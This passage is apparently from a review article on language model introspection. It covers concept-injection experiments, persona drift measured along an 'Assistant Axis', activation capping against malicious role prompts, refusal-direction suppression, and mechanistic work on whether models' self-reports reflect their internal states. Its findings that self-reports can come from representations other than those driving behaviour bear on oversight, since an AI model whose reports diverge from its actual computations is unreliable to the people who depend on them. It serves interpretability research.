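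Lu and colleagues also followed the models' position on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to reflect on the model's own processes and demands to describe its experience had this effect. In one such message, the user accused the model of "still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine", and in another, the user asked what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but for little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The word "drift" may therefore suggest too gradual a process.

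For anyone who asks a model about its inner life, this is a serious complication. The question can change who answers, and the character who replies may be more inclined to poetic confession than the Assistant. The finding doesn't automatically carry over to injection experiments, whose brief, neutral questions are a long way from these provocations. Researchers could check by holding the model in place. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which replaces an activation h by

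h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis and τ a minimum value. If the component of h along the axis falls below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise nothing changes. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on standard tests. If a model's reports about itself changed under capping, they would depend on the character at least as much as on the state they describe.

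### Two readings of the Assistant's reports

On one reading, the Assistant is the character through which the network reports on itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey lean towards this reading. They describe a shift from simulation to "enaction", in which the network stops predicting a character's words from the outside and treats them as its own actions, which will shape what it reads next. The Assistant has especially low entropy on its own text and made no false reports in Macar and colleagues' test, and both findings fit this reading.

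The alternative is that post-training has produced a character who talks as if it could introspect. It claims to have written friendly, fluent prose, denies having written prose that reads as human, and hesitates to take credit because modesty is part of the role. Most of the evidence on recognising earlier text fits this reading at least as well. The text is available to any reader, the scores are often modest, and a good sense of the Assistant's style would be enough to produce them. A model could have this knowledge of the character without observing its own current state.

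Injection is harder to explain this way, because it leaves the text unchanged. A character with no access to the network's state would report injections equally often whether or not one had occurred. Gemma's Assistant doesn't, so its reports must depend in some way on that state. The character may still determine how readily the model reports an injection. When Macar and colleagues suppressed the direction that underlies Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false reports rose from zero to 7%.

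## Noticing a planted thought

Researchers usually can't check a model's reports about its internal states, because they don't know which states it is in. Concept injection solves this by letting them put a known state into the model. Lindsey published the first results in October 2025, and several groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. Some models can evidently detect that something inside them has changed, but it is less certain that they can identify the change.

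### How a trial works

For the experiments in his Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Lindsey drew up a list of 50 random words. He gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by one of the words, c, and recorded the residual stream in one layer at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the same measurement over other words:

v(c) = h(c) − average of h over other words

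In the test itself, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so in half of the trials. The experimenter then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" From just before this question until the end of the reply, software adds a multiple of the vector at every token, in the layer where Lindsey recorded it:

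h ← h + α v(c)

The strength α has to fall within a fairly narrow range, high enough for the model to detect the concept but not so high that the concept takes over and the model writes things like "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The same α can also produce pushes of very different sizes in different layers. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that concept vectors become about twenty times longer between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma 3 27B. They therefore set the strength relative to the length of the activation at each token, so that 0.2 means a push one fifth as long as the activation.

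Control trials use the same prompt without a vector. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades every reply and counts it as a success only if it is coherent, claims an injection, names the right concept and makes the claim before it mentions the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model infers the injection from words it has already written. With "amphitheaters" injected into a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

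### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in a layer about two thirds of the way up the network. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 control trials.

A rate of 20% measured on 50 words has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points, and choosing the best layer and strength after the fact makes the result look somewhat better than it is. For example, Gemma succeeded on 38% of the 50 concepts that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used to choose their setting, but on 33% of 100 new ones. Finding no false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the difference between injection and control trials is too large to be chance.

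However, Claude might report an injected thought only because the vectors make it say "yes" to everything, so Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. Claude didn't say "yes" more often. Or the vectors might make Claude more inclined to talk about the injected concept, and claiming to detect it might be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model would talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

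The model seems to need to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

Vectors without a clear meaning gave a first hint that noticing and naming might be separate abilities. Random vectors had to be considerably longer before Claude noticed them, and even then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. Claude noticed the negatives of concept vectors about as well as the concept vectors themselves. In both cases, the words it then named had no apparent pattern and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that Claude made them up.

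### Telling a thought from the page

An injected vector comes from activations that a text produced, so the model might mistake it for text. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept into the tokens of an unrelated sentence. He asked the model to repeat the sentence and, in a separate prompt, to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models he tested performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Removing the instruction "Answer immediately" substantially reduced the Opus models' performance.

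In the Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Lindsey doesn't find this especially surprising. Attention heads in early layers could retrieve the words of the text while later heads retrieve more abstract content, so the two questions would use different heads. The model can also answer the second question without noticing the injection, because a vector for "bread" makes "bread" a likely reply. The experiment shows that the injection doesn't overwrite the text, but not that the model detects the injection.

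Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the distinction harder, using models that also take images. On each trial, the model had to name the main object it saw, say whether someone had injected a thought, and name the thought. With a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and named it correctly, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. In 972 trials with no injection, it reported one only three times.

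But the separation broke down easily. Gemma listed the injected concept as a visible object in 22.7% of trials at a strength of 0.2, and in 51% at 0.4. When the image showed an unrelated object, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and fully correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. A pizza vector made from images and added at the image tokens led Gemma to describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. A low rate of false reports under one prompt therefore does not guarantee a low rate under another.

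### Thinking of a word on request

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their internal states when asked to. He told Claude to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the sentence's tokens and the vector for that word.

The similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but in both cases it was above that of words the prompt hadn't mentioned. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums had nearly the same effect as the instruction. Other sentences that mentioned the word in a positive or negative way produced a much smaller difference or none, so the tone around the word does not explain the result. All the models Lindsey tested showed the basic effect. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation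 of the word faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had practically no influence on what the model wrote.

None of this requires introspection, as Lindsey acknowledges. He suggests that the instruction marks the word as worth attending to, through a mechanism that models probably learned for cases where a user asks them to talk about a topic. The experiment still shows that a model can carry a concept through a whole sentence without expressing it in the text. It leaves open whether the model could report such a concept, which would be hard to test here because the prompt already contains the word.

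### Detecting something without knowing what

Lindsey's count of successes requires both detection and correct naming, but an injection affects the two differently. The network computes the score of each word w from its final vector, roughly as the product of that vector with an output vector u(w). If the later layers passed the injected vector on unchanged, the score of w would rise by

α ⟨u(w), v(c)⟩

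For the word "bread" and a bread vector this is large, so the injection directly favours the right name but not the word "yes".

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows that models can often name an injected concept when they don't have to detect it. The experiment used Mamba-3 and Nemotron, models in which a running memory replaces some or all of the attention. The experimenters wrote the start of the reply, including the claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to fill in the word. After "lightning" was injected, both models ranked that word first, whereas without the injection it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. Across all the concepts, Mamba-3 ranked the right word first in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99.

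Lederman and Mahowald looked for the opposite case, detection without naming, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and counted only replies that addressed the question coherently. In the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither made a false report in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-report rates of several per cent remain possible. Qwen never named more than 13.9% of the concepts correctly, and Llama never more than 12.9%.

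When the models named the wrong concept, their most frequent guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The rest tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. If the models had a blurred view of the concept, their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content and then guess.

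They tested this idea in three further experiments. First, they replaced the model's "Ok" early in the conversation with the concept itself, for example "Bread." In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Without injection, the replacement produced no false reports, so the models were not simply reacting to the strange word in their own turn. Second, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that the vector no longer acted on the reply. Qwen detected nearly as many injections as before, but after injections in the middle and late layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Third, they measured when the guesses appeared. Qwen's first token was often "yes", and its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections in layer 20 and about 43 for layer 35.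 If the model had recognised the concept when it detected the injection, it would have had no reason to take longer over the right answer. The delay makes more sense if continued steering gradually pushes the model away from "apple".

For these two models, then, correctly naming the concept is poor evidence that the model has read the content of its state. Lindsey himself had written that the naming was unsurprising, since steered models tend to talk about the concept anyway, and that the detection was the part that needed explaining.

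Gemma may be an exception. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the same vectors while asking only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the concept's exact name in 3.3% of these trials, against 31.3% when the prompt asked about injected thoughts. Steering alone would not obviously produce such a gap. But small changes in a request can greatly alter which word a model is likely to give. Without any injection, Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word" and about 2% after "Pick a random word". Asking for the first word that comes to mind may likewise have common answers that crowd out the injected concept. None of the other four models that could do both tasks named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of them, fewer than under steering alone.

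Detection also depends on content in a weaker sense, since Claude noticed abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" more often than other concepts. A detector can respond more strongly to some directions than others without indicating which one is present, just as a smoke detector may be more sensitive to burning oil than to burning paper but sound the same alarm for both.

### Injecting into an earlier turn

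In Lindsey's experiment, the vector is still active while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply. They switched the injection off before asking their question, so only the cached keys and values could carry any trace of it. They also supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token, so the model had no chance to reason aloud or notice the injected concept in its own output.

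With a plain question, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone who sampled a few hundred answers would have concluded that the model noticed nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explains how earlier internal states can reach later tokens and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and to 0.8% without one. If half of the trials contained an injection, a "yes" would be right about 98% of the time, and about 38% of the "no" answers would be wrong.

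The document helped for some reason other than its accuracy. Balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correct answers with and without injection) was 84% when the prompt paired the document with a false statement that researchers had finetuned the model's weights, but only 70% with the correct description of the method. Balanced accuracy also reached 84% when meaningless filler text replaced the document and the model got a vague question about whether some concept "seems particularly salient". In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

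These swings make it difficult to attribute a fixed detection ability to a model. The network carries the information in all of these conditions, and the prompt affects whether it reaches the answer. To trace this information, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts the vector in a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the best conditions, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60 of 64 and then dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without injection.

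Injection could cause a "yes" without the model detecting it. On questions with obvious answers, injection changed the probabilities by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions the increase was larger than on the questions about injection. The vector may therefore have some general effect on answers the model is unsure of. The researchers point out that if the vector makes a concept more prominent, the model can answer the vague question correctly by saying that something is prominent, without any idea that its state is abnormal.

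Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Steering alone can't explain correct answers here, because a vector for "death" doesn't favour the digit next to "death". In the best condition, the model's choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of 3.17 (log₂ 9). It picked "programming" almost every time that concept was injected and "death" in 89% of cases, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Without a list, the model failed to identify the concept, according to a LessWrong post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about the same experiments.

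So the cache keeps some content for later use, which is more than Lederman and Mahowald's models showed in their replies. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of a vector can persist without the model recognising them as a thought. If the cache contains something like "death", then "death" in a list will match it best, just as it would if the earlier text had been about death. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and add that the best score on the list came from a prompt under which detection was no better than chance. In their main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

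### Tampering or mere oddness

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection to detection itself. In Lindsey's design, the statements "someone has changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A model that can recognise only the second would score the same as one that recognises the first.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which disturbs the model through its input. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. Like steering, this pushes the model towards the concept, but the activations still follow from the text in the ordinary way.

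When the only possible answers were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false reports on normal trials. But they also often classified gaslight trials, where the manipulation was in the prompt, as injections. That error alone doesn't count heavily against them, because the prompt had in a sense planted a thought and the models had no better option. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose injection disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

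Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't claim that models lack introspection, and they couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used. The three-way result is also somewhat ambiguous. The gaslight instruction is visible in the prompt, so a careful reader could identify those trials without access to internal states. A model that misses it may have trouble with the task generally, which would make its failure weaker evidence about introspection. Singh and colleagues also note that a system could monitor its own states well without knowing where a disturbance came from.

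Some of Lederman and Mahowald's controls support the objection. They asked Qwen whether it detected an injection in another model, and for many injection layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better settings, the injected model claimed in 29% of coherent trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. This tendency appears only when the question resembles the injection prompt, not with ordinary yes-or-no questions. At the better settings, though, Qwen said "yes" more often to questions about its own state than to any of these control questions, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on that difference.

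Another kind of test doesn't ask for a yes-or-no answer. Zou and colleagues showed three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a list of ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. The model had to give that token's label or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, the models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. A general tendency to say "yes" can't produce this result, because it doesn't favour any one position.

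Zou and colleagues also replaced a token on the list with the concept word itself, without injecting anything. The models seldom picked it out, so the odd word did not have the same effect as the vector. Random vectors of the same length didn't have that effect either, which suggests that the models respond to more than the size of a disturbance. Both results count against the idea that these models simply report any irregularity, but one unexpected word is a much milder manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed. Control trials also went badly with some labels. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

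### Noise that means nothing

A concept vector always brings words with it, which complicates every one of these experiments. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used disturbances without any meaning. Dropout sets each number x in an activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). Gaussian noise adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

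dropout: x → 0 or x/(1−p)
Gaussian noise: x → x + ε

Dropout and Gaussian noise both leave the average of x unchanged, but they produce different patterns even at similar overall strength. The variance under dropout is x² p/(1−p), so large numbers change a lot and a zero stays zero, while the variance under Gaussian noise is σ² for every number.

Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which one it was. At suitable strengths, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were right every time. To check whether the disturbance simply drew answers towards the disturbed sentence, they also disturbed one sentence and asked an easy question about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Such a pull would have made about half of these answers wrong, but accuracy stayed above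 95% over a range of strengths at which the models could already locate the disturbance. For most models, they also ruled out that the model was picking the sentence to which it assigned a lower probability.

When models were given a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it, none said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time when nothing had happened. At the highest strengths in the usable range, most said "yes" on at least 66% of dropout trials and 96% of noise trials. A yes-bias therefore can't easily explain the results for meaningless disturbances. These results don't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, however, because a model can tell that a sentence was disturbed without knowing whether the disturbance was in the text or in its activations.

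When Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a disturbance was dropout or noise, without giving examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B rose with the disturbance's strength. The same happened with the labels "masking" and "jitter", but with none of 50 unrelated pairs such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". These two models also learned more slowly from examples with swapped labels. A single signal that responds to anything unusual couldn't distinguish the two disturbances. At least in these models, some information about the kind of disturbance reaches the answer and is linked to a word that describes it. The task was hard for the other models, though most could learn it from examples in the prompt.

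Most of the models Fornasiere and colleagues tested seem to notice noise easily, but the Claude models Lindsey tested seldom noticed random vectors, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random vectors hardly changed Qwen's answers. The experiments differ in many ways. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the output of every layer and made the model choose between fixed answers, whereas Lindsey added one fixed direction in a single layer and let the model answer in its own words. Whether a model can detect random changes depends on such details.

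### From planted states to ordinary ones

Introspection would be most useful for ordinary states, which nobody has planted. A doctor who asks a model why it recommended a drug, for example, wants to know what the recommendation depended on. Noticing a planted thought shows that a model's statements about itself can draw on more than its training data and the visible conversation, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary processing they can draw on.

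The trace of an injection may be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to every token of one of them, and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. When the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, the probe was right 99% of the time in the released base model, and the model's own answers were right 90% of the time. Before training, when the weights were still random, the probe was right 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing. In a further experiment with stronger injections, random networks still carried a detectable trace 256 tokens after the list.

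Random networks have no knowledge of themselves, so the trace must be a by-product of how the architecture passes vectors along. A model still needs training to answer the question correctly, but Rubin and colleagues argue that it can succeed by reading an obvious trace, without any general ability to inspect its computation. Accuracy also depended heavily on the injection layer, falling from 90% at layer 0 to 38% at layer 6.

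If the models rely on anomaly detection, they would also have trouble noticing influences that are normal in context. An anomaly detector responds when a state differs from what the context would lead one to expect. When a conversation about baking makes a model represent bread, the state is expected, so the detector doesn't respond. It also wouldn't respond to a bias that influences the model's answers in every conversation, because the bias's effects would be part of what is normal. A model could therefore become very good at noticing injections and still be unable to say what its recommendation depended on.

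Lindsey points out, however, that models don't encounter concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for another purpose, presumably one that involves ordinary states. That purpose might be checking whether a word fits what the model was about to say, as in the prefill experiments, although in Opus 4.1 that ability depended on a different layer from the detection of injected thoughts. He thinks the simplest explanation of his results is that models have several separate circuits, each with a narrow use. If he is right, success at detecting injected concepts wouldn't predict success at detecting confidence or motives, so researchers will have to test each kind of ordinary state separately.

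## What happens inside the model when it reports a state

A reply such as "Yes, I detect an injected thought" doesn't show how the network produced it. Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind such replies in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and followed the effects through the later layers.

### A default "no"

They first took one component at a time and replaced its output with its average output in runs without an injection. If the model needs that component to detect injections, it should then detect fewer. Replacing the output of a layer's attention part made little difference. Replacing the output of layer 45's feed-forward part had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

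To see what the feed-forward parts compute, the researchers used transcoders. These are separately trained approximations that break a feed-forward computation into many features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable. For every feature they calculated how far it pushes the answer towards "yes":

push = activation × ⟨w, u(yes) − u(no)⟩

Here w is the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, and u is the output vector of a word. Macar and colleagues took the 200 features that push hardest in the other direction, towards "no", as candidates for what they call gates. Many of these features respond to text just before or inside a negative answer. They are often most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, even if the researchers reverse the sign of the injected vector.

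A single feature can't produce this pattern. It reads the residual stream through one weighted sum, so a vector that lowers its activation will raise it when reversed. Something between the injection and the gates has to respond first. Macar and colleagues found such features, which they call evidence carriers, mostly in the layers right after the injection, while the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. In simplified form, with v for the injected vector and α for its strength,

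carrier: e = max(0, α⟨w, v⟩)
gate: g = max(0, b − Σ c·e), with the sum running over all carriers

where w is now the direction a carrier responds to, c its weight and b the gate's resting value. If one carrier responds to a direction and another to its opposite, one of them becomes active whichever sign the injection has, and the gate falls. With the gates low enough, the model no longer defaults to "no".

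Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections or to abrupt turns in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little.

### Testing the gates

When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but reset the top gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their low injection values in a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in at most 25.1% of trials. Lowering the gates is therefore necessary for most detections, but only partly sufficient. The 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" had no comparable effect, so an injection seems to cause a report by removing a push towards "no" rather than by adding one towards "yes".

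The evidence for the carriers is less direct. Removing the top-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly, which is consistent with many features each contributing a little. But removing all the carriers connected to the most important gate roughly doubled its activation, both for "trees", which the model detected in 97% of trials, and for "monuments", which it never detected. The gate's activation correlates only weakly (−0.23) with how often the model detects a concept, so this one gate explains little of why the model detects some concepts more often than others.

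Naming the concept depends much less on the gates than detection does. When Macar and colleagues wrote the claim of having detected a thought into the reply and let the model fill in the word, it named the concept correctly in 57.7% of trials, and in 46.2% with the gates reset. Detection peaks with injections in the middle of the network, whereas naming improves towards the end. This makes sense if detection takes several layers of further computation after the injection. A vector injected late can still favour the right word, but it leaves few layers for detection.

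### Vectors that push towards "yes"

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still say that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model agree with things. Macar and colleagues cite Victor Godet, who found that steering Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much when he asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when he asked about injected thoughts. (Godet later found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers.)

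Macar and colleagues tested the objection in its simplest form, in which a single direction decides everything. They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction d. Any concept vector then splits into two parts:

v = ⟨v, d⟩d + remainder

Both parts carry about the same amount of relevant information. The detection rate for well-detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they received the first part from a poorly detected concept, and to 44.4% when they received the remainder. For poorly detected concepts, the corresponding exchanges raised the rate from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%. If only the first part mattered, exchanging it would have swapped the two groups' detection rates, and exchanging the remainders would have changed nothing.

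This excludes d as the sole cause, but perhaps the true "yes" direction is slightly different, and the remainder contains part of it. The researchers got similar results with a direction fitted to predict detection, which makes this less likely. Another experiment doesn't depend on finding the right direction. Suppose the model reports an injection whenever ⟨w, v⟩ exceeds a threshold t, for some fixed w. The threshold can't be negative, because the model answers "no" when v is zero. Reversing v reverses the sign of ⟨w, v⟩, so ⟨w, v⟩ and ⟨w, −v⟩ can't both exceed t. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts A and B and injected A − B and B − A. Both injections were detected in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of poorly detected ones, which a rule based on a single direction can't explain.

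Still, a "yes" direction may contribute, as Macar and colleagues accept. A concept's position along d accounts for 31% of the variation in detection rates, the whole vector for 44%, and the activations of features in later layers for 62%. These experiments also don't exclude a bias without a fixed direction. If any sufficiently large push switches off a general tendency to say "no", the model might also say "yes" to other questions it would normally answer "no". This is a real possibility because the gates are linked with negative answers of all kinds. The swaps and opposite pairs don't test it, because the model was asked only about injected thoughts.

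### Where the information gets lost

Zou and colleagues criticise the use of transcoders, which may not match the network's own computation, and the use of a second model to grade free-form replies. Their task needs neither, because the model only has to locate an injection among ten tokens or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer and intervene on the network's own attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights.

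Researchers found two groups of attention heads in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that affect how the models report the position of an injection. An optimisation procedure selected 32 gate heads in the middle layers, about 3 to 4% of all heads, for their joint effect on whether the model names any position. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position it names. To separate the two roles, the researchers started from a run without an injection, then gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads kept their normal outputs, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads supplied a position. In those cases, information about where the injection happened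 was present in the network but did not reach the answer.

The gate heads were selected for their effect on the answer, but they also affected it for new concepts and with other labels, and random sets of the same size from the same layers had less effect. Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the model located well with concepts it located badly. Both kinds produced changes of similar size inside the gate heads, differing by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22 for the keys. But the heads' queries picked up the well-located concepts 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly, so whether the model reports a change depends partly on how well the heads are tuned to it.

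Macar and colleagues had found attention unimportant. The two results need not conflict, since Zou and colleagues disturb a single earlier token, and only attention can carry information from there to the answer. In the original design, the vector is also present where the model answers, so the feed-forward layers can respond to it there. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* suggests a link between the two results, though only in models finetuned to introspect. Under strong injections, some attention heads in these models attend more to the disturbed token, regardless of the injection's sign.

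The nine-sentence test of Rubin and colleagues shows a similar gap between what the activations contain and what the model reports. When the injections were at layer 6, OLMo 3 32B located only 38% of the disturbed sentences, while a linear probe located 83%. This is the most direct comparison of the two, but it somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples, whereas the model had none. The probe result is also purely correlational, but Zou and colleagues changed the components that carry the information and saw the answer change.

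The two groups got different results with random vectors. In Zou and colleagues' task, models injected with random vectors named the correct position in only 0% to 7% of trials, and they named positions no more often than they did without any injection. In Rubin and colleagues' task, OLMo located random vectors at layer 6 in 32.6% of trials and concept vectors in 42.8%, compared with 11% for guessing. Rubin and colleagues used different models, disturbed whole sentences and didn't offer "none" as an answer. A weak signal could be enough for a model to choose among nine sentences but not enough to overcome a default answer of "none".

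Both groups got their best results with injections in the network's earliest layers. Zou and colleagues chose layer 0 for Llama and Gemma and layer 3 for Qwen. At these layers, a token's vector still represents little more than the token itself. A disturbance there resembles a strange input more than a thought the network has formed, and nearly all the layers can still process it.

### States that can be put into words

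The experiments with gates concern whether a model reports a change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which contents a model can name, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream h in layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same position t and at later positions t′, averaged over a thousand texts:

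J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

Combining J(ℓ) with the output vectors gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to say "soccer" at some point, if the occasion arises. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the J-space is the set of combinations that so few directions can form.

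When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, "soccer" was active just before it answered. Swapping it for "rugby" made Claude say "rugby". A result like this was expected, because the method selects directions by their effect on output. In a more informative test, the researchers split ordinary concept vectors, made the same way as Lindsey's, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and this fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

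The researchers found much the same with injected thoughts. They wrote into Claude's reply a claim that it had detected something, so the experiment tested whether Claude could name an injected thought, not whether it could detect one. Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", which was already active in the J-space while Claude read the question. When they injected the direction for "lightning" into the user's message, Claude named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before. Injecting only the part of a concept vector outside the J-space rarely led Claude to name the concept correctly, even at several times the strength.

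A state can strongly influence what a model does without being available for report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text, Claude still answered "yes" to a question about an anomaly. It could do this without using the J-space representation it needed to name the language, which complicates any simple rule about what a model can report.

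Asking about a state can also bring it into the J-space. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, no line lengths appeared there. When asked how long a line was, it represented the number in the J-space and correctly answered 46. After the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered 65, but the same replacement did not move its line breaks. Claude's answer is thus accurate but comes from a different representation than the one that determines where the line ends, so a user who asked why the line broke there could get the right number from a process that didn't cause the break.

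The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and swaps involving small numbers often failed. The model may therefore still be able to report states outside the J-space that the lens misses.

### Whether a report and a decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for exactly this kind of split between a decision and the report about it. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between two objects, such as washing machines or hotels, on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had five hidden weights p, and the right choice was the object with the higher value of

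U(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is an attribute such as price or noise, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model saw only choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

After 1,000 training steps, the preference weights inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but only at about 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. At 1,000 steps, the model was therefore already using the preferences to make choices, but its reports barely reflected them.

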